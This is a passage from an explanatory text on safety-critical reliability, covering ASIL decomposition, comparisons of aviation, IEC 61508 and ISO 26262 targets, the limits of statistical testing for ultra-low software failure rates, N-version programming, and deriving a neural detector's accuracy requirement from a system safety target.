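The letter in brackets records the original level.

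One hazard of an airbag, for example, is that it could inflate without a crash. ISO describes a design with two independent accelerometers, mounted along different axes, and two independent firing circuits. The airbag inflates only if both circuits close. If preventing unwanted inflation were an ASIL D requirement, the designers could develop each channel to ASIL B(D), because either channel can prevent it alone.

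The division is valid only if each channel satisfies the original safety requirement by itself and the two are sufficiently independent. Designers therefore look for causes that could affect both, such as a shared power supply, and for ways a failure in one could spread to the other. Two copies of the same program on identical chips are generally not independent enough. Using different technologies makes independence easier to argue. Schrade finds that a parking brake able to slow the car, or an electric drive that recovers energy while braking, can reduce the assurance required of the main brakes.

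Decomposition can also make a different hazard worse. An airbag that needs both circuits to close will not inflate in a crash if either one fails, so the chance of no inflation roughly doubles. That hazard has its own safety goal, which the two-channel design does not help meet.

Decomposition leaves the hardware targets unchanged. The two airbag channels together still have to meet the ASIL D values, including the PMHF target of 10⁻⁸ per hour. Decomposition also doesn't multiply failure probabilities. If every level made failure ten times rarer, two B channels would together make it 100 × 100 = 10,000 times rarer, the same as one D channel. But ASIL B and C have the same PMHF target and ASIL A has none, so the targets for C(D) and A(D) cannot be multiplied.

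Decomposition mainly relaxes the development methods required for each channel, and nobody knows the probability of the mistakes that those methods miss. If two teams develop separate programs from the same faulty description of what a crash looks like to the sensors, both programs may be wrong in the same crash, however carefully each team followed the methods for ASIL B. Decomposition is best understood as a judgement that two independent defences, each developed with moderate care, are about as good as one developed with great care.

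### Comparing the three standards

| | Airliners (section 25.1309 and DO-178C) | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Average probability per flight hour | Probability of failure on demand, or dangerous failures per hour | Average probability per hour of operation |
| What the target applies to | One failure condition | One safety function | Violation of one safety goal |
| How severity sets the level | Worst effect on the aircraft and its occupants | Through the accident frequency that the user tolerates | Together with exposure and controllability |
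| Number at the strictest level | 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per demand (SIL 4) | Below 10⁻⁸ (ASIL D) |
| Software | Objectives for each level; no failure rate follows from them | Methods for each level; a company that meets all requirements may treat the target as achieved | Methods for each level; the rate covers random hardware failures only |

ASIL D, SIL 3 and development assurance level (DAL) A are not equivalent, although comparison charts often place them side by side. DAL A has no numerical target of its own. The ASIL D target is below 10⁻⁸ per hour, the lower limit of the SIL 3 range, so by the numbers alone ASIL D would belong beside SIL 4.

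A catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft can kill hundreds of people, while S3, the highest severity class for cars, can mean a single death. Car makers account for exposure when assigning the ASIL, so a failure that is dangerous only in a rare situation gets a lower one. Aircraft makers leave the severity class unchanged and may include the probability of the situation in the fault tree.

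ISO 26262 accepts some single failures that violate an ASIL D safety goal, provided that they are a small enough share of the total and the PMHF stays below its limit. Aviation bans any single failure that causes a catastrophe, so a steering controller that meets ASIL D could be unacceptable in an airliner even if its failure rate were low enough.

### A million cars at the limit

A target of 10⁻⁸ per hour allows a noticeable number of failures in a large fleet. Suppose that a million cars each run for 400 hours a year and that one ASIL D safety goal is exactly at the limit. The expected number of violations is

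1,000,000 × 400 × 10⁻⁸ = 4 per year.

The target applies to each safety goal separately. If the cars had twenty such goals, all at the limit, the total would be eighty a year.

ISO stresses that whether a violation causes harm depends on whether people are exposed to the hazard when it occurs and whether they can control it. If the violated goal is the one on full braking and the cars spend a quarter of their hours on busy motorways, an average of one of the four violations each year would happen there. With a C3 rating, we would expect more than a tenth of such events to end in harm, so the whole fleet would have between 0.1 and 1 harmful motorway events a year, plus any on other roads.

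Exposure also explains why a lower level can be reasonable for an equally deadly malfunction. Besides counting occurrences, analysts can rate exposure by the share of driving time, with E4 for more than 10% and E3 for 1% to 10%. Take two malfunctions, both S3 and C3, one of them dangerous during 30% of driving time and the other during 3%:

| Share of driving time | Level | Violations allowed per year | Expected in the dangerous situation |
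|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (E4) | D | 4 | 4 × 0.30 = 1.2 |
| 3% (E3) | C | 40 | 40 × 0.03 = 1.2 |

The tenfold looser target exactly offsets the tenfold lower exposure. This doesn't continue below ASIL C, because ASIL B has the same 10⁻⁷ limit and ASIL A has none. The offset also depends on the exposure rating, on which the specialists in the pod study often disagreed.

Reports of false braking on American trucks suggest that it usually does no harm. The Brake Report's *NHTSA Expands Probe into Daimler Trucks Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* describes a federal investigation that reviewed reports on 347 vehicles. These included 24 crashes, 13 injuries and one death, so about 7% of the reports involved a crash. The true share could well be lower, since drivers have less reason to report brief braking on an empty road than a rear-end collision.

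The PMHF would cover these events only if broken hardware caused them. An emergency braking system can also brake because its radar or camera wrongly detects a bridge as an obstacle, even though every part works as designed. ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards like this one.

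## How much evidence a very small failure rate needs

The standards for aircraft, industrial plants and cars let a designer show by calculation that hardware meets its failure-rate target, but none has a comparable calculation for software. The obvious alternative is to run the finished system and count its failures. How long it has to run depends on the target.

### Testing without a failure

If a system fails at a constant rate λ, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is exp(−λT). Suppose that an assessor wants to show that the rate is below a certain limit. The usual approach is to make the test so long that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of getting through it:

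exp(−λT) = 0.05, so T = 2.996/λ ≈ 3/λ.

If a system runs for 3/λ hours without a failure, the assessor can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below λ. A system with a rate of λ or higher would pass this test at most one time in twenty. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the test takes 3 × 10⁹ hours, or about 342,000 years on one unit. Running a thousand units at the same time would shorten it to about 342 years.

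For a protective function, the assessor counts demands instead of hours. The chance of handling n demands without failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability of failure on demand, so the number of failure-free demands needed is about 3/p. The table shows both calculations for the upper limit of each safety integrity level (SIL) in IEC 61508.

| Target | Limit per hour | Failure-free hours | Years on one unit | Limit per demand | Failure-free demands |
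|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 | 10⁻¹ | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 342 | 10⁻² | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,420 | 10⁻³ | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,200 | 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 |
| Catastrophic condition in an airliner | 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ | 342,000 | – | – |

A test laboratory can simulate 3,000 pressure surges but cannot accumulate 3,420 years of operation. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software, but acknowledges that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

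The system also has to be much better than the limit to have a fair chance of passing. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it has a 22% chance of passing, and if the rate is a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%.

A test that allows one failure has to be longer. The assessor now needs the probability of zero or one failures to be 5%:

exp(−λT) × (1 + λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 4.74/λ.

For SIL 3, permitting one failure lengthens the test from 3,420 years to about 5,400, and permitting two lengthens it to 6.3/λ, or about 7,200 years. The assessor should choose the permitted number in advance. If the assessor plans for no failures and extends the test only when one occurs, a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

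### How software can have a failure rate

Software does not wear out, so it may seem odd to give it a rate at all. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain that the randomness comes from the inputs. Suppose that each input has a probability p of triggering a flaw and that K inputs arrive per hour. The probability of a failure within t hours is then very nearly

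1 − exp(−Kpt),

which is the formula for hardware with a failure rate of Kp. Like the error rate of a learned component, this rate depends on the input distribution.

Butler and Finelli of NASA used a requirement that the probability of failure during a ten-hour flight be at most 10⁻⁹, which is ten times stricter per hour than the usual aviation figure. To meet this requirement, a flight-control program that receives ten inputs a second could fail on no more than about three inputs in 10¹⁵. If ten thousand copies of a program that just met the requirement were tested at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

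Faster testing helps only when a system receives inputs infrequently. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before a failure is 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, but 1.1 million years for one that receives ten a second. The tester also has to know the correct output for every input, and working that out often takes longer than running the program.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is probably not practical in all cases. He therefore expects standards to omit an objective for quantifying it, and warns that companies that only follow the standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. This is compatible with Butler and Finelli's result, which concerns extremely low failure rates in fast systems.

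### Extrapolating from debugging

Developers usually fix a program when it fails, and it becomes more reliable as they go. Reliability growth models fit a curve to this improvement to predict the failure rate after the latest fix. If developers could trust the curve far beyond the data, they could estimate a very small failure rate without waiting for the rare failures.

Butler and Finelli fitted curves to data from an earlier experiment on six programs. One program failed on 98% of its inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. On its fitted curve, each fix cut the failure rate by a factor of about four. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing at normal speed. Across the six programs, the estimated time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000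 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that faults causing frequent failures tend to show up early, so the ones that remain are harder to find and removing each one helps less. In test data from a military command system, the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution.

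### Several versions of one program

Hardware designers reach low failure rates through redundancy, and researchers proposed doing the same for software in the 1970s. In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs from one specification, and a voter takes the majority answer. If the versions failed independently, modest testing of each would be enough. In Butler and Finelli's example, three versions run once a second, and each fails on one input in a million. The probability that at least two fail on the same input during an hour is then about

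3 × (10⁻⁶)² × 3,600 ≈ 10⁻⁸.

Without independence, the probability could be anything from zero to about 10⁻².

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a 28th program that they had checked extensively.

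Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about seven inputs in 10,000. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect about 126 inputs with multiple failures. The difference is about a hundred standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

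Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a line but forgot one of the possible orders of the points. The shared faults appeared in programs from more than one university, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several.

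Redundancy still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.00004 for groups of three versions, about 17 times lower than for single versions. If the versions had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than 600-fold.

Littlewood and Strigini describe how failures can coincide even when the programmers share no background or habits. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each version gets a hard input wrong one time in a hundred, and that no version ever fails on the rest. Each version fails on one input in 10,000, so independence would predict that two fail together on one in 10⁸. In fact they fail together on

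0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶,

a hundred times as many.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading proponent of N-version programming, objected that the experiment measured a casual process and "classroom programmers". He and his former students argued that 200 tests were far too few and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also reported that identical faults had been rare in their own six-version experiment.

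Knight and Leveson replied that the programmers had done their own testing before the 200 acceptance tests, and that the resulting programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates were available. Counting identical faults was also the wrong way to test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. None of the critics had published a statistical test of independence. A later NASA-led experiment with 20 versions, whose team included one of the critics, did run such a test and also rejected independence.

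The two sides also defined failure differently. One critic held that the voting system fails only if a majority of versions give the same wrong answer, since otherwise the voter can detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson counted any input on which most versions were wrong as a failure. The right definition depends on the system. In a Swedish railway system they mention, disagreement between two programs turns the signals red, which is safe, but an airplane that needs continuous control cannot stop in the same way.

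Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied and did not claim that multiple versions are useless. Butler and Finelli add that no such experiment can establish independence at the very low failure rates where it matters most. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and do so independently, they would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If they actually fail together once in 10⁷ hours, a hundred years of testing would still most likely show no joint failure, and the versions would appear independent.

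The high cost of writing several versions of a program used to discourage developers, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the approach again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Hard inputs remain a problem, and versions written by one model may share more mistakes than versions written by separate teams.

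### What a failure-free record is worth

The 3/λ rule limits how often a test passes a bad system. An assessor would usually rather know how likely the system being tested is to keep working. Littlewood and Strigini estimate this with Bayesian statistics. The assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate (the prior) and updates it with the test results.

They first consider an assessor who knows almost nothing and treats all rates as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

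t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

When t = t₀, this probability is one half. After a thousand failure-free hours, the system therefore has an even chance of running another thousand without failure, a 10% chance of another 9,000, and a 0.1% chance of another million. It would need to have already run for a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of running for another billion.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that this prior is unrealistic, since assessors usually know something about how the developers worked. But this knowledge has to be very strong to make up for a short test. In their example, the requirement is an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the test lasts a thousand. Before the test, the assessor must believe that the chance is 46% under one suitable prior, or 49.9% under another. Nearly all the assessor's confidence therefore has to come from something other than the test.

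One possible source of evidence is the developer's track record. If n earlier projects all met the requirement and the assessor has no other information, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes therefore leave about an 8% chance that the new program falls short. This calculation assumes that someone verified the ten earlier programs and that the new one is similar to them, though nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are.

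Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method could validate such low failure rates for complex software, and that better statistics would not help because there is too little evidence. They suggested designing systems so that safety does not depend on software failing so rarely. Draft guidance for the British nuclear industry already assumed that safety-critical software could never have a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴.

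### Confidence that a program has no faults

*Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) describes two extreme positions on what evidence a reliability claim needs. The "statistical" position requires statistical evidence from realistic testing or operation, while the "perfectionist" position requires convincing evidence that the software has no faults. Rushby's idea of possible perfection connects the two by assigning a probability to the software being fault-free, and later work has made the connection more exact.

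The main tool is conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can justify. In the conservative version, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation takes the worst result across all prior distributions consistent with them. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the simple case of an expert's claim about a single probability. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) combines confidence in fault-freeness with failure probabilities. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives a general solution.

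Suppose that an assessor is 90% confident that a program has no faults and has no opinion about how often it would fail if it had some. The program has handled k demands without failure, and the question is whether it will handle k more. Let u be the probability that a flawed version would survive k demands. Then

P(no failure in the next k) = (0.9 + 0.1u²) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1u).

If u is close to 1, the flaws are so rare that they will probably not matter in the next k demands either. If u is close to 0, the program would almost certainly have failed already. The probability is lowest, at 97.4%, when u is about 0.49, so the assessor can claim at least that much whatever the flaws are like, compared with 50% for someone who starts with no knowledge. The table gives the minimum for other starting points.

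| Prior confidence in no faults | Next period as long as the past one | Next period ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 60% |
| 90% | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

The length of the record matters only relative to the length of the prediction, so a long record supports a long prediction. The minimum never falls below the prior confidence that the program has no faults, however far ahead the assessor looks, because a program without faults will never fail. That suits aviation's requirement that a catastrophic failure condition should not occur in the whole life of an aircraft type. But most of the 97.4% comes from the initial 90%, and the failure-free record adds only 7.4 percentage points.

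A single failure proves that the program has a fault. Since the assessor has said nothing about how unreliable a faulty program might be, the guaranteed probability then falls to zero. Salako and Muhammad show that to avoid this, the assessor also needs evidence that the program is very reliable even if it has a fault.

The initial 90% is also hard to justify. By the formula for track records, eight earlier programs known to be free of faults would support it, but nobody can confirm from operation alone that a program has none. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Littlewood, Rushby and Strigini, 2014) proposed testing the approach experimentally. Salako and Muhammad accept that demonstrating extremely high reliability is often infeasible and that the assessor's initial beliefs strongly influence the result.

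### Proof and partial proof

A mathematical proof that a program matches its specification is perhaps the best reason to believe that the program has no faults. Littlewood and Strigini point out that people can make mistakes in a proof and proof software can have faults, though better techniques can reduce both. They see a more fundamental weakness in that a proof relies on a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong. The 737 MAX crashes had this kind of cause, since the software met its requirements but the requirements were flawed.

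In 1993, the two authors thought that proof might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that it did not yet do so for any. Researchers have since proved larger programs correct. Salako and Muhammad's examples of evidence for reliability include the 2009 verification of seL4, the core of an operating system.

A proof that covers only part of a program can also reduce the amount of testing needed. For a known input distribution, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates the exact failure probability on the program paths where the mathematics is manageable. It uses random sampling for the rest, so the statistical uncertainty comes only from that part. Suppose analysis shows a program is correct on 99.9% of inputs, weighted by how often they occur. To show an overall failure probability below 10⁻⁶ per input, sampling only has to show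 a probability below 10⁻³ within the remaining 0.1%. This takes about 3,000 failure-free samples from that region, instead of three million from all inputs.

The saving depends on knowing the distribution of inputs in service. If inputs from the unproved region are ten times as common as assumed, the guaranteed limit on the failure rate is ten times higher.

### Service history

Operation in service can provide far more hours than any test, and with real inputs, but the evidence carries over to a new use only if that use resembles the old one. Suppose a program fails only on one kind of demand, and that kind is ten times as common in a new plant. Then 3,000 failure-free demands that support a limit of 10⁻³ in the old plant support a limit of only 10⁻² in the new one. Laboratory tests have the same problem, since testers have to guess how common each kind of input will be.

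The arithmetic also assumes that the tests are independent. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces a million in 28 hours, but consecutive pictures are nearly identical, so they provide much less evidence than pictures of a million different scenes. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that, in the worst case, ignoring even very slight correlations between failures can make reliability claims dangerously optimistic.

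Someone also has to notice and classify the failures. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. If the log records only that the monitor failed, the assessor does not know which. The paper shows that an assessor who tries to use such data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Classifying a failure correctly is also hard. When the monitor brakes and nothing happens, investigators have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the reconstruction depends on a model.

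### Staged deployment

A company can also begin with a small fleet and expand it as failure-free operation accumulates. Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe a version of this called confidence bootstrapping, which uses conservative Bayesian inference to predict failure-free operation over a limited future period. The small initial fleet limits the harm from early failures, and each stage provides evidence for the next.

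A company with 90% prior confidence that a program is fault-free could let each stage after the first include as much operation as all the earlier stages combined. If nothing has failed so far, each of these later stages would have at least a 97.4% chance of passing without a failure. For the first stage, the company has no operating record and can rely only on its 90% prior confidence, so that stage needs close supervision or a setting in which a failure would do little harm.

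Staged deployment lets the company operate while it collects evidence of a low failure rate, but it does not reduce the amount of evidence needed, and the public bears some of the risk in the meantime. The method also depends on conditions staying the same as the fleet grows, which is doubtful if the fleet expands into new cities or goes through its first winter. Driverless-car companies expand in roughly this way, and the same calculation applies to them, using miles.

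### When the software changes

All these methods assume that the system stays the same. A thousand industrial controllers running continuously accumulate 3 × 10⁷ hours in 3.4 years, enough to support the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour if none of them fails. If the manufacturer updates the software every three months, each version accumulates only 2.2 × 10⁶ hours. Those hours alone, again with no failures, support a limit of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the SIL 1 range.

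Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, so the earlier hours may not count as evidence even when an update changes only a few lines. They cite evidence that some large systems eventually reach a point where a fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. To keep using the old evidence, the developer needs separate grounds for believing that the change did no harm, such as a design that keeps the parts of the program well isolated.

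Restarting the count of failure-free demands after a fix can be less cautious than keeping the failure on record, because it discards evidence about the program's quality. Salako and Muhammad (2025) revisit a 1997 calculation by Littlewood and Wright, in which a program must be shown to have a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands. If all failure probabilities are equally plausible at the start, this takes 4,602 demands without failure. Suppose the program fails on demand 1,000 and the developers fix the fault. If they restart the count, they need 5,602 demands in total. If they keep the failure on record and assume that the fix changed nothing, the total is 9,229.

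Researchers have extended conservative Bayesian inference to use evidence from before a system was changed. According to Salako and Muhammad (2026), one method assumes that the new version is an improvement, and another also uses prior confidence that it has no faults. Both can help when the new version has little operating history, but the developer has to justify the assumption of improvement for each update. This is particularly hard for a learned component, because retraining can alter its behaviour on inputs unrelated to the reason for the update.

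## From a system target to an accuracy requirement for a learned component

An aircraft system's fault tree has no obvious place for a neural network's mistakes. The recommended practice leaves programming errors out of the tree, and a network's wrong answers are neither programming errors nor broken parts. Pai, at NASA's Ames Research Center, gives the network its own failure probability and uses the system's target to calculate how accurate the network must be.

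### Whether a deterministic network can have a failure probability

A frozen network of the kind Pai considers always gives the same answer for the same image, so if it overlooks a sign in one image, it will overlook the sign whenever that exact image recurs. Its errors are therefore systematic, but safety engineers have traditionally used failure rates only for random hardware failures.

Pai defines the failure probability as the share of inputs that the network gets wrong, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in use:

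P(failure) = Σ e(x) P(x),

where P(x) is the probability of input x, and e(x) is 1 if the network's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose that a detector misses every sign with the sun directly behind it and finds all others. If 1% of the sign images at an airport have the sun in that position, the failure probability there is 0.01.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the same formula for the probability of failure on demand of conventional software. The randomness comes from the inputs, as in Butler and Finelli's account of software failure rates. Bev Littlewood gives the same answer to the objection that systematic failures cannot have a probability, in a message to a mailing list of safety engineers that Tockey (2015) reproduces in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*. He had been giving that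 answer for thirty years.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* disputes a further assumption, that software is equally likely to succeed each time it runs. One of its examples is a program with a counter that works 65,535 times and fails the next time. Another program mishandles 29 February. If someone had started it on 1 March 2016, it would have run correctly for 35,040 hours and then failed on 29 February 2020.

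The example of the counter depends on memory, which Pai's network lacks because each answer depends only on the current image. The leap-day example is harder to dismiss, because a sign detector might face an equivalent in the first heavy snowfall. Snow has some frequency over a long enough period, so the failure probability still exists, but a value measured from March to October doesn't account for snow. Pai accepts that engineers can only estimate the true value.

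### Khlaaf's objection

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues against applying hardware safety methods to machine learning at all. In her view, measuring software as if it failed at random is technically infeasible and does little to uncover the design flaws that cause systematic failures. She holds that both problems are even worse for machine-learning models.

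Whether it is feasible to measure a failure rate depends on the size of the target. A rate of one in a billion is too low to measure by counting failures, but a few thousand representative images are enough to estimate an error rate of one in ten. Khlaaf also relies on the claim that machine-learning models behave non-deterministically. That is true of a chatbot that chooses its words partly at random, but not of a frozen image detector, and randomness would in any case be a reason to use probabilities. Her own framework needs probabilities because it combines the severity of a hazard with its likelihood. In one example, she rates biased output from a language model as "occasional", which means a probability between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹. She leaves open how an analyst should determine such likelihoods.

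Her point about design flaws is stronger. Developers can't learn from a 1% miss rate that every missed sign had the sun behind it. If they see only the percentage, they may add training images of all kinds and leave the flaw in place. A fault tree doesn't help either, because it represents the network as a single component with one failure rate. Pai's method sets a requirement, but someone still has to examine the failures and sort them by condition to find the pattern.

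Khlaaf also doubts that rigorous development, the usual remedy for systematic failures, works as well for learned models. Their design determines how they learn but not what they learn, and many established techniques, such as static analysis and formal verification, do not carry over to them. If she is right, evidence about the development process is weaker support for the safety of a network than for that of conventional software. The safety case must then rely more on measured performance, which makes a well-defined failure probability more important.

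Khlaaf and Pai agree that any claim needs a defined operational domain, Khlaaf to identify hazards and Pai to specify which inputs occur and how often. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) adds that the definition of an error should correspond to a failure of the whole system. Missing a sign in one image may be harmless if the system has eleven more chances to find it.

### From a minor failure condition to one missed image in ten

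Pai's example is an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. It warns the crew when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A neural network checks each camera image for the sign, and post-processing confirms the sign if the network detects it in enough images out of a sequence of twelve. The network, its pre-processing and this confirmation step form the learned component.

The pilots are the main protection because they watch for the signs themselves, and the alert helps if they are distracted. A malfunction of the alert is therefore only a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. For the next step, Pai uses an earlier study of the same system, whose fault tree limited the probability of missed signs to 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. The study assumed four-hour flights with two signs each, so it halved this limit to get a requirement per taxi operation,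 meaning one encounter with a sign. The probability that the learned component fails to confirm a sign may therefore be at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, the aircraft covers about 46 metres in the three seconds allowed for the pilot to react and another 20 metres while braking. If the camera has to pick up the sign from 85 metres away, about 19 metres remain for detection. The aircraft covers that distance in 1.2 seconds, so the system needs about ten images per second to get twelve in that time.

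Pai requires at least six detections out of twelve, so seven misses are enough to prevent confirmation. If p is the probability of missing the sign in one image, and the images are independent, then

P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images are misses. At p = 0.1, exactly seven misses have a probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ and exactly eight 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. The remaining terms are negligible, and the total is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. The formula reaches the limit at p = 0.124. Pai chooses 0.1 to leave a margin, so the network has to find the sign in at least 90% of the images that contain one.

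A target of one failure in 5,000 has turned into an accuracy requirement that sounds easy, mainly because of the confirmation rule. If five detections were enough, the formula would allow a miss probability of about 0.17, but if the rule required seven, it would allow only about 0.08. The earlier study had combined a threshold of five with a miss probability of up to 0.19, using a different distribution. By Pai's formula, those values would leave about four signs in 10,000 unconfirmed, twice the limit.

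A lower threshold also makes false alerts more likely, and the calculation does not include them. Pai assumes that the camera works, that nothing in view resembles the sign, and that a sign is present. He acknowledges that leaving out false detections makes the requirements too optimistic.

One of his additional requirements is hard to apply. It limits the share of misses in a sequence to 0.187, which is the expected share plus one standard deviation. Three misses in twelve exceed this limit. A network with a miss probability of exactly 0.1 would have three or more in 11% of encounters, although the post-processing would still confirm nearly all of those signs.

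### Twelve images of the same sign

Twelve images taken within 1.2 seconds show the same sign in the same light through the same lens. If a reflection hides the sign in the first image, it probably hides the sign in the second too. Pai concedes that the images are not independent, so the binomial formula does not strictly apply.

The effect could be very large. Suppose that in some encounters all twelve images share one cause, so that the network either finds the sign in all of them or misses it in all of them. In the other encounters, the images are independent. In both cases the miss probability for a single image is 0.1. This is illustrative arithmetic, not a measurement:

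| Share of encounters with fully correlated images | Probability that a sign is not confirmed |
|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.15% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1% | 1 × 10⁻³ |
| 10% | 1 × 10⁻² |
| All | 0.1 |

The margin disappears once 0.15% of encounters, about one in 670, are fully correlated. If all encounters are fully correlated, the probability is 500 times the limit.

Pai defends his assumption by arguing that the requirements meet the target "by construction", because random behaviour lies between the best case, in which the network is always right, and the worst, in which it is consistently wrong. However, a real network can fall between random behaviour and the worst case. Every row of the table satisfies the requirement of 0.1 per image, but only the first two satisfy the target for the sign.

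His better argument is that the formula only sets the requirements, and engineers must verify them with realistic, correlated images. One of those requirements is the original limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, which a network whose misses cluster would not meet. By the 3/λ rule, showing with 95% confidence that a network meets this limit takes about 15,000 separate encounters without an unconfirmed sign. That is feasible, but it means that meeting the 0.1 shows only that a network may be good enough to test, not that the alert is reliable.

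How much errors cluster depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021), which proposes a structure for safety cases in automated driving, gives the example of a sensor that misjudges the position of an oncoming car. If rain or snow disturbs the measurements, it may be reasonable to treat the errors as independent, but if the car's surface reflects badly, the problem will continue from one measurement to the next.

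For a vehicle, how many errors occur in a row can matter more than how often errors occur on average. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that detecting the vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection frequency of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much greater effect. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes an automated vehicle that loses track of a stopped car after nine consecutive misses and hits it after five more. If the probability of a miss is 0.1 per image, the probability of fourteen misses in a row is 10⁻¹⁴ if they are independent, but 0.1 if all fourteen share one cause.

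Conventional software has the same problem. Bishop (1993), in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, studied 30 faults in two versions of a program for shutting down a nuclear reactor. Each fault affected a connected region of possible inputs. When he chose inputs at random, the program failed at a constant rate. When each input differed only slightly from the last, as in a real plant, the average rate was very similar but the failures came in clusters. Testing a sign detector on shuffled images could likewise give the right average failure rate but hide the clusters.

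Networks differ from Bishop's programs in that, as Zhao notes, they can give different answers to two images that look the same to a person. A confirmation rule works well against errors that appear in one image but not the next, so a network with many scattered errors could be safer in this system than one with fewer errors that persist.

### Generalisation error and the number of test images

Developers never see every input that a network will receive, so they need to know how well it does on new ones. A network's generalisation error is its expected error on new inputs drawn from the same distribution as those it receives in use. Pai shows that when each answer is either right or wrong, this error equals the failure probability as he defines it. The sign detector's generalisation error must not exceed 0.124.

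The error on the training images is a poor estimate of this, because training has adjusted the network to those particular images. Developers instead measure the error on test images that they have kept apart. To find out how many they need, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that an average over n independent samples is far from the true value:

P(|measured error − true error| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

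He wants the measured error to be within ε = 0.012 of the true one, which is half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124. He allows a probability δ of 10⁻³ that the sample misleads by more than that. The number of images is then

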